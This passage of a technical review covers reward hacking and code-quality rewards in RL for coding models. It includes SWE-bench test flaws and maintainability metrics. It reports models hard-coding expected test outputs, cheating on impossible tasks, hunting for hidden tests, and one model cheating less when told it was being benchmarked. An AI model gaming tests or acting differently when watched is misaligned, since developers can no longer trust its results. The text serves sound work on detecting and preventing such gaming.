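A gap of 30 points could mean that 30% of the median programs are lookup tables, or that 75% of them mishandle lists of even length. Some failures on held-out tests also happen because the tests are flawed. For example, an eleventh test might call the function with an empty list and require an error with the exact message "no median for empty data". If the task didn't specify how to handle empty lists, a correct solution that returns nothing for them would fail.

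| Cause | Typical sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Special-casing of the test inputs | Fails nearly every held-out test | Hide the tests that set the reward, and have a grader read the code |
| A narrow fix | Fails one kind of input | Add tests for that kind of input |
| An over-strict test | Other valid solutions fail it too | Correct the test, or state the requirement in the task |

*Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for studying these failures, therefore counts a program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones as reward hacking only if an additional grader finds test values copied into the code, or hard-coded return values that could not work in general. The hacking rate is the share of such programs among those that pass the visible tests. Dividing by all programs would be misleading, since a model too weak to pass any visible test would get a hacking rate of zero.

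Special-casing seems to be most common on problems that the model can't solve. *X-Coder* (2026) examined 700 programs that its RL-trained model wrote for 175 competition problems. Sixty contained special-casing: 56 hard-coded the sample inputs and outputs, and four returned a constant or a similar guess. Of those 60, 59 failed every hidden test, and the other passed because it also contained a correct algorithm. Special-casing therefore appeared in 44% of the 134 programs that failed, but in only one of the 566 that passed. The count doesn't include programs from the model before reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether training made special-casing more common.

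An overly strict test can also encourage special-casing if the model can see the test. Suppose seven of eight programs solve the task but fail the test, while the eighth passes by checking for the test's input and returning the expected value. GRPO then strongly reinforces the eighth program and discourages the other seven.

### Wrong patches that passed SWE-bench

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, consists of real problems that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent writes a patch (a set of changes to the project's code), and the benchmark runs tests that human developers wrote alongside their own fix. Some of these tests failed before the fix and should now pass, while others should keep passing.

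*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) looked for patches that passed these tests but were still wrong. One task concerned PolyFit, a function in the plotting library seaborn that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values. It had to handle missing data. In the project's own test, x and y were missing from the same rows. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that removed missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if the two lists then had different lengths. The patch passed the test, but it breaks when only an x value is missing. If x is missing from one row and y from another, the lengths match, and the code would pair x values with the wrong y values without raising an error. The patch is a narrow fix rather than a trick to fool the test, which happened to check only the case that the patch handles.

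They found 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had counted as correct: 176 in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks, and 169 in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people had already checked. Only 36 tasks had inadequate tests, 23 in Lite and 26 in Verified, with some in both. But the leaderboards hold patches from many agents for each task, so a weak test can let through dozens of wrong patches. The corrections affected 40.9% of the entries on the Lite leaderboard and 24.4% on the Verified one. The true number of wrong patches may be higher, since the method finds only the errors that its new tests trigger.

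Some of the errors came from the program that reads the test results rather than from the tests. It searched the log line by line and misread any test whose entry ran over two lines. In one Django task, it recorded a line of description, "Regression for #9362", as the name of a test. More than half of the tasks in both subsets had log-reading errors, and a better log reader exposed 64 wrong passes in Lite and 79 in Verified. In training, the same bug would reward failed tests, even if the tests themselves were good.

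### Broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

After finding flaws in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit found that about 30% of those tasks appear to be broken.

An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two separate ways. In one, investigator agents ran the tests and inspected the code several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task. The agent review judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the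 filter did not flag, so both figures omit any faults it missed.

Some tasks failed good solutions because the tests enforced details that the instructions never mentioned, or because the instructions left out requirements that nobody could reasonably infer. Other tasks passed incomplete solutions because the tests covered too little of the requested feature. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. OpenAI attributes much of the problem to the source of the tasks. A test that a developer wrote to check one particular change may reject other ways of making it. Developers who build training tasks from project histories will carry the same faults into the reward.

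### Special-casing in Claude models

During its evaluations, Anthropic noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes returned the expected test values instead of writing a general solution, according to the model's February 2025 system card. The model usually did this after several attempts at a general solution had failed.

The company has since tested for the behaviour with impossible tasks, where no honest solution can pass the tests, so any pass counts as cheating. However, Anthropic (2025) had to correct the figures for these tasks in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

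More recent figures give the share of impossible coding tasks on which each of two models cheated, with and without an instruction not to. The figures for Claude Mythos Preview come from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, and those for Claude Opus 4.7 come from the technology site allthings.how.

| Model | No instruction | Instruction against cheating |
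|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Without an instruction not to cheat, Opus 4.7 cheated as often as Opus 4.6. The newer models improved at obeying that instruction when it was given. All six figures are multiples of one fortieth, so each may come from as few as 40 attempts. If so, Mythos Preview's 7.5-point lead in the first column is a difference of three attempts and could easily be chance, but the drop from 37.5% to 12.5% in the second column probably isn't. These rates are also weak evidence about ordinary work, where most tasks have an honest solution.

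Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes an AI judge that read samples of training episodes and flagged attempts to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. On a large family of coding tasks, such attempts earned a reward in about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models from Opus 4.6 onward. Including unrewarded attempts, the judge flagged 20% to 28% of episodes on tasks that the recent models shared, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. A lookup table built from visible tests would not count under this definition, so the 0.06% figure doesn't show that special-casing has disappeared.

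The same system card reports that, early in the run, people reading transcripts noticed that some computer-use tasks rewarded the model for guessing passwords. Anthropic then audited all its computer-use tasks, found that about half either rewarded some form of cheating or made it easy, and removed those tasks from future runs. The earlier checks had missed the loopholes because they used weaker models that could not find them, and nobody had rechecked old tasks after the checks improved. Newer models may also find loopholes in coding tasks that earlier models missed, so a developer should retest those tasks with each new model.

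*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company included impossible tasks in a broader set of alignment tests for its next model. The newest comparison, from outside the company, is peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026). It reports cheating rates of about 10% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on an unfinished benchmark of tasks that tempt models to cheat. On one of these tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, but this fell to 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. On an ordinary coding task with a flawed grader, Fable 5.2 still exploited the flaw. peralice calls the findings tentative, but they are a reason to measure special-casing on ordinary tasks as well as on obvious traps.

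### More tests, and tests the model cannot see

The simplest repair is to add tests. If a wrong program fails on a fraction $f$ of inputs, the chance that $n$ random tests all miss the fault is

$$(1 - f)^n$$

If a median function fails on 40% of lists, ten random tests miss the fault only 0.6% of the time. If a fault affects one input in a hundred, even 100 random tests miss it 37% of the time. Random tests are therefore good at exposing lookup tables, but they often miss rare cases such as the one in seaborn, which somebody has to think of.

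Hiding the tests that set the reward works well against special-casing, because a model can't copy values it hasn't seen. The 59 special-cased programs in *X-Coder* that failed every hidden test would have earned no reward. The drawbacks are mostly extra computing time and less feedback for a model that is debugging its work. Hidden tests also make vague instructions more harmful, because the model can no longer learn an unstated requirement by reading the tests. The tests must also be fully out of the model's reach, since in the episodes that Anthropic's judge flagged, models searched for hidden tests, among other things.

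Once hidden tests set the reward, the developer should calculate the gap from another set that never affects training.

### Generated tests

Writing tests by hand is slow, so Yu, Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o. The model first found the file, function and lines where a new test belonged, then wrote the test. They sampled it 61 times for each task at different levels of randomness, because more varied attempts exposed more weak spots. They ran each new test on both the agent's patch and the human developers' fix. If the two behaved differently, two of the researchers read the code and decided which was wrong.

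The tests cost an average of $1.60 per task to generate, and running them took 300 hours on cloud servers. Generating tests for 10,000 training tasks would therefore cost $16,000, plus computing time and human review. The method is good at finding narrow fixes, but it needs a trusted solution to compare against. It can also wrongly flag a correct solution that differs from the trusted one in a detail the task leaves open.

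Newly invented problems have no human solution, so the expected test outputs must come from somewhere else and may be wrong. *X-Coder* reports an error rate of 5.27% per generated test. If the errors are independent, a set of 20 tests has a 66% chance of containing at least one. A reward that requires every test to pass would then reject correct programs on about two-thirds of the problems.

*X-Coder* instead rewards each program for the fraction of tests it passes, so one bad test lowers a correct program's reward by only a twentieth. All eight programs in a group also face the same tests, so a bad test that fails all of them leaves the advantages unchanged. A bad test is more harmful when its mistake matches a common wrong answer. If the model that wrote the tests also mishandled lists of even length, its tests would reward every program with the same fault and penalise the correct ones.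 A drawback of rewarding the fraction is that the median function that mishandles even lengths would earn 0.6 instead of nothing.

### Checking tests against several correct solutions

To find over-strict tests, a developer can collect several solutions that work in different ways, read them to confirm that each is correct, and run the tests on all of them. Any test that one of these solutions fails needs review. In the median example, a solution that returns nothing for an empty list would fail the test that requires a particular error message.

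If 30% of valid solutions would fail a test, five independent valid solutions have an 83% chance of including at least one that fails. Most of the work is in getting the solutions, since somebody has to confirm that each one is correct without relying on the tests. Five solutions from the same model may also share an assumption and so pass or fail together.

This check can't find weak tests, because correct solutions pass those too. To find them, the developer should also run the tests on deliberately wrong programs, such as the lookup table and the version that doesn't handle even lengths. If a wrong program passes, a test is missing.

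### A second grader that reads the code

A person or another model can read the code and catch special-casing that the tests miss. The grader in *Countdown-Code* receives the program and both the visible and hidden tests. Running the grader only on programs that pass the visible tests saves money, since the others get no reward anyway.

A grader that searches for hard-coded values will sometimes flag good code. The one special-cased program in *X-Coder* that passed its hidden tests had a correct algorithm next to the leftover samples, and many legitimate programs contain fixed tables, such as the number of days in each month. If the grader's output becomes part of the reward, the model may also learn to write overfit code that doesn't look hard-coded, such as a complicated formula that fits only the visible tests. The held-out gap should reveal this, so the grader works best alongside hidden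 tests.

AI graders also seem less sensitive than people to weak tests. The engineers in OpenAI's audit chose low coverage as the main fault more than twice as often as the agent review did, and the two agreed on the fault in 74% of the tasks that the agent review had flagged. But the engineers' audit took 1,430 reviews, with five engineers on each of 286 tasks, and this process would be far too slow for grading every program in a training run. People are more useful for checking a sample of the AI grader's decisions. Judging whether a project's maintainers would accept a correct patch requires a different kind of review.

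### Instructions at the time of use

Users of a finished model can't change its reward, but they can use the prompt to ask for a general solution, forbid special cases for the tests, and tell the model to report any test that seems wrong or impossible to pass. Asking for these reports gives the model an acceptable way to stop when it can't solve the problem.

Such an instruction takes almost no effort to add, and a similar one cut Opus 4.7's cheating on impossible tasks from 45% to 12.5%. It made much less difference with Opus 4.6. *Reward Hacking* reports that on impossible tasks in a graphical interface, Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24.0%), while Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8%. It is therefore worth testing the wording on the model being used and keeping a few tests that the model cannot access.

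## Judging and rewarding code that people can maintain

Better tests catch code that gives wrong results, but they can't catch code that works today and will cause trouble when somebody changes it. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Introducing FrontierCode*, from an open-source C++ tool called jsonschema. The task was to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints "warning:" and sends the message to standard error, and to use it for every warning in the project. For warnings that ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and wrote the other lines directly to standard error. The output is the same as if it had used the function throughout. But if a developer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of these warnings will go there.

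Developers have four common ways to judge working code, and each has its own gaps.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers' decisions | Whether the people who run a project would accept the code | Costs that appear later; reviewers are also inconsistent |
| Static analysis | Faults and complexity that a program can find without running the code | Design, project conventions, and whether the code does anything useful |
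| AI reviewers | A model's rating of the code against written criteria | Whatever the criteria leave out; superficial edits also shift the ratings |
| Cost of later changes | Whether the code still works after rounds of new requirements | The skill of whoever makes the changes affects the result too |

Programmers seem to care more about maintainable code than researchers do. *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2025) reports on two workshops in which practitioners put maintainability and readability first and warned that generated code may create work that accumulates over time. In the 109 papers that Sun and colleagues reviewed, security was the most studied quality, with 33.6% of the total, compared with 17.2% for maintainability and 12.9% for readability.

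### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the most direct test of maintainers' decisions. It recruited four active maintainers of Python projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 tasks, and either accepted each patch or requested changes. The models were three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.7 and 4.5), Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. Nearly all the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

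The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without knowing which patches came from people. They accepted only 68% of these. Reviewers' standards differ and change over time, so a model shouldn't be expected to reach 100% either. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68.

After this adjustment, the merge rate was 24.2 points below the automated test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the difference was 34.9 points. One can estimate the averages behind these two figures from the figures themselves.

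| Outcome | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Patch passed the tests | 58% |
| Maintainers would merge it | 23% |
| Maintainers would merge it, adjusted for the human baseline | 33% |

METR concludes that roughly half of the patches that pass the tests would not be merged, even after the adjustment. The standard error understates the uncertainty in the gap because it leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline. With 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would raise the baseline and make the gap look larger. But METR also removed leftover debugging files and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models.

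Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor (for example, it was verbose or ignored the project's standards). Part of the 24-point gap therefore comes from incorrect patches that passed the tests, rather than from code that is hard to maintain.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches also changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 had fewer outright failures and more patches whose only fault was quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. Quality can evidently improve between releases, though the results don't show which part of the training improved it.

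For the same reason, the study can't show that reinforcement learning caused the gap. It doesn't compare any model before and after that stage. The agents also had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor normally revises a patch after review. METR says that better prompting could probably fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025. There is little evidence that the gap was growing. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but when METR counted only models that were the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

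Asking maintainers to read every patch is too slow for routine testing. FrontierCode, the benchmark from the AI company Cognition that includes the jsonschema task, instead has them write down their standards once. More than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each of its 150 tasks. Some of their criteria are ordinary tests. Others limit which files a patch may touch or how much it may add, and an AI grader checks style and design. Each criterion is either a "blocker", which would stop a merge, or a lesser mark of quality. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero.

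In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score, 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Kadam (2026) ran the benchmark on newer models in October for *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies that also reports new experiments. The quality criteria lowered their scores by only 1.25 to 7.59 points. These drops aren't directly comparable with METR's gap because some of FrontierCode's blockers already concern quality, such as keeping a patch within its proper scope.

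### What a static score measures

Static analysis is the cheapest of the four measures. Wakamatsu, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *PreMaQ*, use two typical scores. The Code Smell Score starts from the complaints of Pylint, a program that checks Python code for errors and poor style:

$$\text{CSS} = \max\left(0,\; 10 - 10 \times \frac{5N_e + N_w + N_r + N_c}{N_s}\right)$$

Here $N_e$ is the number of errors, and $N_w$, $N_r$ and $N_c$ count warnings, suggested restructurings and breaches of convention. $N_s$ is the number of statements. The Maintainability Index uses size and complexity:

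$$\text{MI} = \max\left(0,\; 100 \times \frac{171 - 5.2\ln(HV) - 0.23\,CC - 16.2\ln(LOC)}{171}\right)$$

$HV$ measures how many different symbols the code uses and how often it uses them, $CC$ counts the independent paths through the code, and $LOC$ counts its lines.

The same change can move the two scores in opposite directions. A program with 20 statements and four minor Pylint issues has a Code Smell Score of 8. If the model adds 20 needless statements that Pylint doesn't flag, the score rises to 9. The Maintainability Index would fall, because doubling the number of lines lowers it by 6.6 points. An extra path lowers it by only 0.13 points, so doubling the length has the same effect as adding 49 paths, and the index mostly measures length. Kadam cites a comparison of 787,562 pairs of human and AI functions in which complexity measures added little beyond size.

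Neither formula requires the code to do anything. Kadam also cites a case in which nearly empty output got a perfect Maintainability Index and had no code smells.

Wakamatsu and colleagues tested four open models on 2,695 Python tasks to see whether a developer could skip these measurements and just choose the largest or most accurate model. The quality scores below are for correct programs only.

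| Model | Parameters | Tests passed | Code Smell Score | Maintainability Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 6.7B | 52.5% | 4.21 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7B | 63.7% | 3.27 | 76.1 |
| Phi-4 | 14B | 64.2% | 3.87 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 27B | 82.0% | 3.87 | 66.2 |

The smallest and least accurate model scored best for quality. This comparison is partly unfair, because a stronger model also solves harder tasks that need longer programs. On HumanEval+, an easier benchmark where all four models passed most of the tests, Qwen3.5 had the best Code Smell Score and the worst Maintainability Index. Among correct solutions to the same task, the best and worst differed by an average of 2.83 points out of 10 on the Code Smell Score and 8.49 out of 100 on the Maintainability Index, so a developer can't tell which solution to keep just from knowing that several models can solve the task.

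Kadam found a much closer link between correctness and quality. Among 13 models, from small open ones to the strongest of October 2026, those that solved more new contest problems also had fewer maintainability complaints per thousand lines, with a correlation of −0.96. These models varied much more in ability than those tested by Wakamatsu and colleagues, and Kadam used a different analyser to count the complaints. A much stronger model will probably write tidier code on average, but when models are similar in strength, the developer has to measure how tidy their code is.

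### How far to trust an AI reviewer

An AI reviewer can consider names, structure and design, which a formula can't. How closely its ratings match people's depends heavily on how the developer sets it up. Kadam cites a benchmark on which AI readability ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. An older statistical formula did better on Java, at 0.31. In other experiments, AI judges changed their scores when researchers renamed variables or added comments, and they favored longer explanations of code where developers preferred shorter ones.

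Kadam's own judge, Claude Opus 5.5 with a correction for length, did much better. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the average of two people's ratings, about as high as the correlation of 0.66 between the two people. The sample mixed weak and strong models, which makes agreement easier than it would be among eight similar attempts by one model during training.

Reviewers also need to know the project. A patch can look fine in isolation but duplicate a function in another file. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), an agent explores the project before it writes a rubric, or list of criteria, for the task. The rubrics exposed unnecessary edits and unhandled edge cases in patches that had passed their tests. Scale Labs, which developed the method, reports that it performed significantly worse when the agent couldn't explore the project.

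### Code that has to grow

The most realistic measure of maintainability is how hard the code is to change later. SlopCodeBench, a 2026 benchmark that Kadam describes, has agents repeatedly extend their own programs as new requirements arrive. It measures verbosity and "structural erosion", the gradual decay of a program's organisation. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded as the code in 473 open-source Python projects. The best agent passed only 14.8% of the checkpoints.

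Telling the agents to write good code lowered verbosity and erosion at the start, but both then increased at the same rate as without the instruction. Reviewing only the first version would therefore have overstated what the instruction achieved.

Another experiment that Kadam cites shows the same weakness in static scores. Programs written by teams of cooperating agents had a high Maintainability Index but stopped working properly after the requirements changed. Having an agent make later changes to the code can expose such problems, though it takes many more model calls than computing a static score. The result also depends on the agent's skill as well as the quality of the code, since a strong agent may manage to extend even badly organised code. A developer comparing two versions of a model should therefore have the same agent extend the code of both.

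### Does training on tests make code less maintainable?

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning, which none of the evidence so far does. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes with PPO and different rewards. They measured maintainability by whether a program passed MyPy, a tool that checks for missing or inconsistent type annotations. These are notes in the code that state what kind of value each function accepts and returns.

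The table gives results on 519 programming problems that the models had not trained on.

| Reward | 0.5B: passes tests | 0.5B: passes MyPy | 7B: passes tests | 7B: passes MyPy | 7B: passes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.7% | 21.8% | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| Tests only | 25.1% | 17.3% | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| MyPy only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| Tests and MyPy | 30.6% | 95.6% | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

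Training on tests alone barely changed the share of the 7B model's programs that passed MyPy. The smallest model's pass rate fell by 4.4 points, which is borderline statistically significant for a sample of this size, and the 3B model's rose by 0.6 points. Most of the untidiness was there before reinforcement learning, and the reward neither fixed it nor clearly made it worse.

Security, by contrast, got much worse after training on tests alone. On 85 database tasks, the 7B model at first wrote 75 programs in which the researchers' detector found no opening for SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands through user input. After the training, it wrote only five, although the share of programs that passed the tests rose from 65% to 87%. The reward may have favoured pasting user input straight into a query because that is an easier way to get the right result, but Yao and colleagues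 did not test this. With the combined reward, the detector found no opening in any of the 85 programs, and 86% passed the tests.

So a developer can't use what happens to one unrewarded quality to predict what will happen to another. Type annotations are also a narrow measure of maintainability. The experiment doesn't show whether training on tests makes programs longer, more tangled or less consistent with the rest of the project.

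### Adding a quality score to GRPO

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, rewarded a broader idea of quality. They combined existing tools such as Pylint and MyPy with checks of their own for complexity, unused code, missing documentation, security flaws, slow operations and poor error handling. Each problem gets a weight from 0.5 for a remark to 10 for a critical fault. If $W$ is the total weight, the quality score is

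$$r_{\text{quality}} = \frac{1}{1 + W}$$

A program with no findings scores 1, and a single minor problem with a weight of 1 halves the score. The full reward was

$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{correct}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{quality}}$$

where $r_{\text{correct}}$ is the share of tests passed. They trained three small models on 200 Python problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro had helped to generate, with and without the quality term. The problems asked the model to improve deliberately poor starter code, since standard benchmark problems were too simple to bring out many differences in quality.

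| Model | Quality without the term | Quality with it | Correctness without the term | Correctness with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 0.567 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.601 | 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.305 | 0.217 |

Code quality rose in all three models. The quality reward didn't reduce correctness in the two larger ones, but OLMo's correctness score fell by 8.8 points, more than a quarter of its original value. The paper's conclusion that correctness did not suffer is therefore too broad. Robeyns and Aitchison also say that the quality reward made programs shorter on average, but they give no figures.

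To check that Qwen hadn't just learned to score well on the analysers, human experts compared pairs of programs, one from each version of the model, shown in random order. They preferred the program from the quality-trained version in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% interval 71.6% to 84.3%). This is the best evidence here that a quality reward can produce code that people like better. However, it covers only one model, and the experts judged which program looked better, not whether it was easier to change.

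The published examples show improvements, such as removing an unused import and adding type annotations. They also include a function from the quality-trained model that is annotated as returning an integer but in one case returns the string "Overflow". A reader who trusted the annotation could write code that fails later.

### An empty file has no faults

Rewarding quality alone can teach a model to write nothing, because empty code has no faults. In early experiments with a reward for security and maintainability only, Yao and colleagues found that their model produced empty code or comments. In their later results with the MyPy-only reward, the 0.5B model nearly stopped solving problems, while the 7B model lost only 2.5 points. In a review, Kadam concludes that the reinforcement-learning methods that avoid such collapses all combine quality with correctness.

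How a developer combines them matters. Let $c$ be 1 if a program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise, and let $q$ be its quality from 0 to 1. Two simple choices are

$$R_{\text{sum}} = c + 0.5q \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_{\text{product}} = c\,(1 + 0.5q)$$

| Program | $c$ | $q$ | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working but untidy | 1 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Tidy but failing | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 |
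| Empty file | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The sum can reinforce an empty file even though it gives the working program more than twice as much, because GRPO compares outputs only with others in the same group. Suppose all eight attempts at a hard problem fail. Seven are serious attempts with a quality of 0.4, and one is an empty file. The sum gives the serious attempts 0.2 each and the empty file 0.5. Their advantages are −0.38 and +2.65, so training strongly reinforces the empty file. With the product, all eight rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

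Lowering the weight on quality doesn't help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which produces the same advantages however small the weight is. Without that division, a lower weight would at least produce smaller advantages.

The problem can persist even when one attempt succeeds. If the working but untidy program replaces one of the seven serious attempts, the advantages under the sum are +2.5 for the working program, −0.5 for each of the six failed attempts and +0.5 for the empty file. The model then learns to write empty files as well as working programs. Under the product, the working program gets +2.65 and every other attempt, including the empty file, gets −0.38.

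The product has little disadvantage compared with the sum. Both formulas equal $1 + 0.5q$ for programs that pass all their tests, so they reward tidiness equally in those programs. The sum also trains a model to tidy its failed attempts, but that is of little use if the tidiest failed attempt is an empty file.

Additive rewards can still work if the model solves enough of its training problems. Yao and colleagues averaged the two scores, and all three of their models improved on both. Robeyns and Aitchison used a riskier formula. If the format check accepts an empty code block, that block scores 0.7, while a fully correct program with two minor problems scores 0.67. Only their weakest model lost correctness, as one would expect if it often produced no working program to compare with its tidy but incorrect ones. Each model was trained only once, so the loss could also be due to chance.

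### Where multiplying goes wrong

Multiplying is safe only if an empty answer gets a correctness score of zero. In a repository task, many tests check that existing features still work, and a patch that changes nothing passes all of those. Suppose a task has 18 such tests and two for the new behaviour, and $c$ is the fraction passed. An empty patch then gets $0.9 \times 1.5 = 1.35$, more than the 1.10 for a complete but untidy solution. The developer should award a quality bonus only if every test passes, or calculate $c$ from the tests for the new behaviour alone.

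A reward for maintainable code should check more than whether the code is valid. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) gives its Pylint reward only to programs that Python can parse, because Pylint's results are unreliable on code with syntax errors. But an empty Python file also parses, so such a reward needs a separate check for empty answers. FrontierCode gives a patch zero unless it clears every blocker, which is a better model for a reward.

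Developers who multiply correctness by a quality term still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for quality. Suppose a passing program earns 1 plus 0.5 times its quality score, and a failing program earns 0. If tidy programs have a quality of 0.9 and pass 60% of the time, while untidy ones have a quality of 0.2 and pass 75% of the time, their average rewards are 0.87 and 0.825. Training then favours the tidy style despite its lower accuracy. With these quality scores, it does so whenever tidy programs pass at least 76% as often as untidy ones. Lowering the weight on quality from 0.5 to 0.2 would reverse the result in this example.

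Finally, both formulas depend on the tests, so a tidy lookup table of the expected answers would earn the full reward and a style bonus.

### Gains that stay inside the analyser

A model can also learn to satisfy an analyser without writing code that people find easier to maintain. To check for this, Kadam used GRPO to train two Gemma 4 models, rewarding code that passed the tests and had no findings from the analysers. He then compared them with a simpler method that needs no training. In this method, the original model writes four programs, and a script discards those that fail the public examples and keeps the one with the lowest weighted total of findings. The trained models also got four attempts, with the best selected in the same way.

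| Measure | 31B: one attempt | 31B: best of four | 31B: trained, best of four | 26B: one attempt | 26B: best of four | 26B: trained, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | 26.5 | 19.2 | 12.9 | 28.9 | 20.7 | 14.0 |
| Cognitive complexity (lower is better) | 9.83 | 8.86 | 8.39 | 9.69 | 9.91 | 9.37 |
| AI judge, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 4.48 | 4.51 | 3.96 | 4.27 | 4.44 |
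| HumanEval+ | 96.1% | 94.0% | 88.3% | 89.2% | 86.4% | 92.9% |
| New contest problems | 27.7% | 29.1% | 28.1% | 23.0% | 24.1% | 22.8% |

Training removed about a third of the issues that remained after selection, but the issue count includes findings from the same analysers that set the reward. The reward did not include cognitive complexity, which measures nesting and breaks in the flow of the code, and neither trained model was distinguishable from the best of four on that measure. The judge slightly preferred the 26B model's code and had no clear preference for or against the 31B model's. Human ratings rose by 0.07 on a five-point scale, well within the margin of error of 0.26.

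On HumanEval+, the trained 31B model scored 7.7 points lower on correctness than the original model's single attempt, but it showed no clear loss on contest problems published after the model's training. Kadam suggests that the models may have seen HumanEval+ in training, or that a model scoring near 96% has more room to fall than to rise. The contest results can't rule out a loss of less than about six points.

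These results are less encouraging than the 78.6% preference that Robeyns and Aitchison found, but they don't contradict it. The experiments used different models, tasks and analysers, and Robeyns and Aitchison compared single outputs from two trained models. Kadam's comparison does show that a developer can often get much of the improvement by sampling several programs and choosing one, so training has to do better than that to justify its cost.

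Asking for better code takes even less effort, but it did not work well. With one attempt per task, an instruction to write high-quality code increased maintainability issues by 4.0 to 7.1 per thousand lines on all four of Kadam's main models. Sun and colleagues also found that prompts for quality had unstable effects when models patched real software.

### Rubrics and reviewers as rewards

Since analysers miss so much, several developers have tried using a reviewing model to provide rewards. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) is the most detailed account by a company that trains its own coding models. The team, at Alibaba, wants a reward to be practical to run at training scale, reflect what the user wanted, and be hard for the model to exploit. It argues that tests are practical to run and fairly robust but cover little of what users want, that AI judges cover more but are easier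 to exploit, and that expert reviewers are too slow.

For web pages, the team uses a rubric for function, appearance, layout and ease of use. A judge that only read the source code could give longer code higher scores just for its length, so the team built one that opens the page in a browser and uses it. This made lengthening the code a less effective way to raise the score. The new judge is good for catching pages that look right in the code but don't work, but using a page in a browser can't show whether the next programmer will understand its code.

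Other projects use reviewers for different purposes. *SWE-RM* (2025) trains a model to score patches without running them and adds that score to the reward for passing tests. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) has an agent write a rubric for each task, covering which files the coding agent should find relevant, what kind of edit it should make, and whether it wastes steps on repeated checks. The rubric rewards an orderly search for the solution, but some of its criteria, such as preserving a property that other code relies on, could also help maintainers.

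Three of these projects report measured gains, but the gains are mostly in solving tasks.

| Project | How it uses the reviewer | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| *The Verification Horizon* | Trains on feedback from users | 13.3 points on a private coding benchmark |
| *SWE-RM* | Adds a reviewer's score to the test reward | 3 points on SWE-bench Verified |
| *Agentic Rubrics* | Chooses the best of 16 patches, without training the coding model | At least 3.5 points over other selection methods on SWE-bench Verified |

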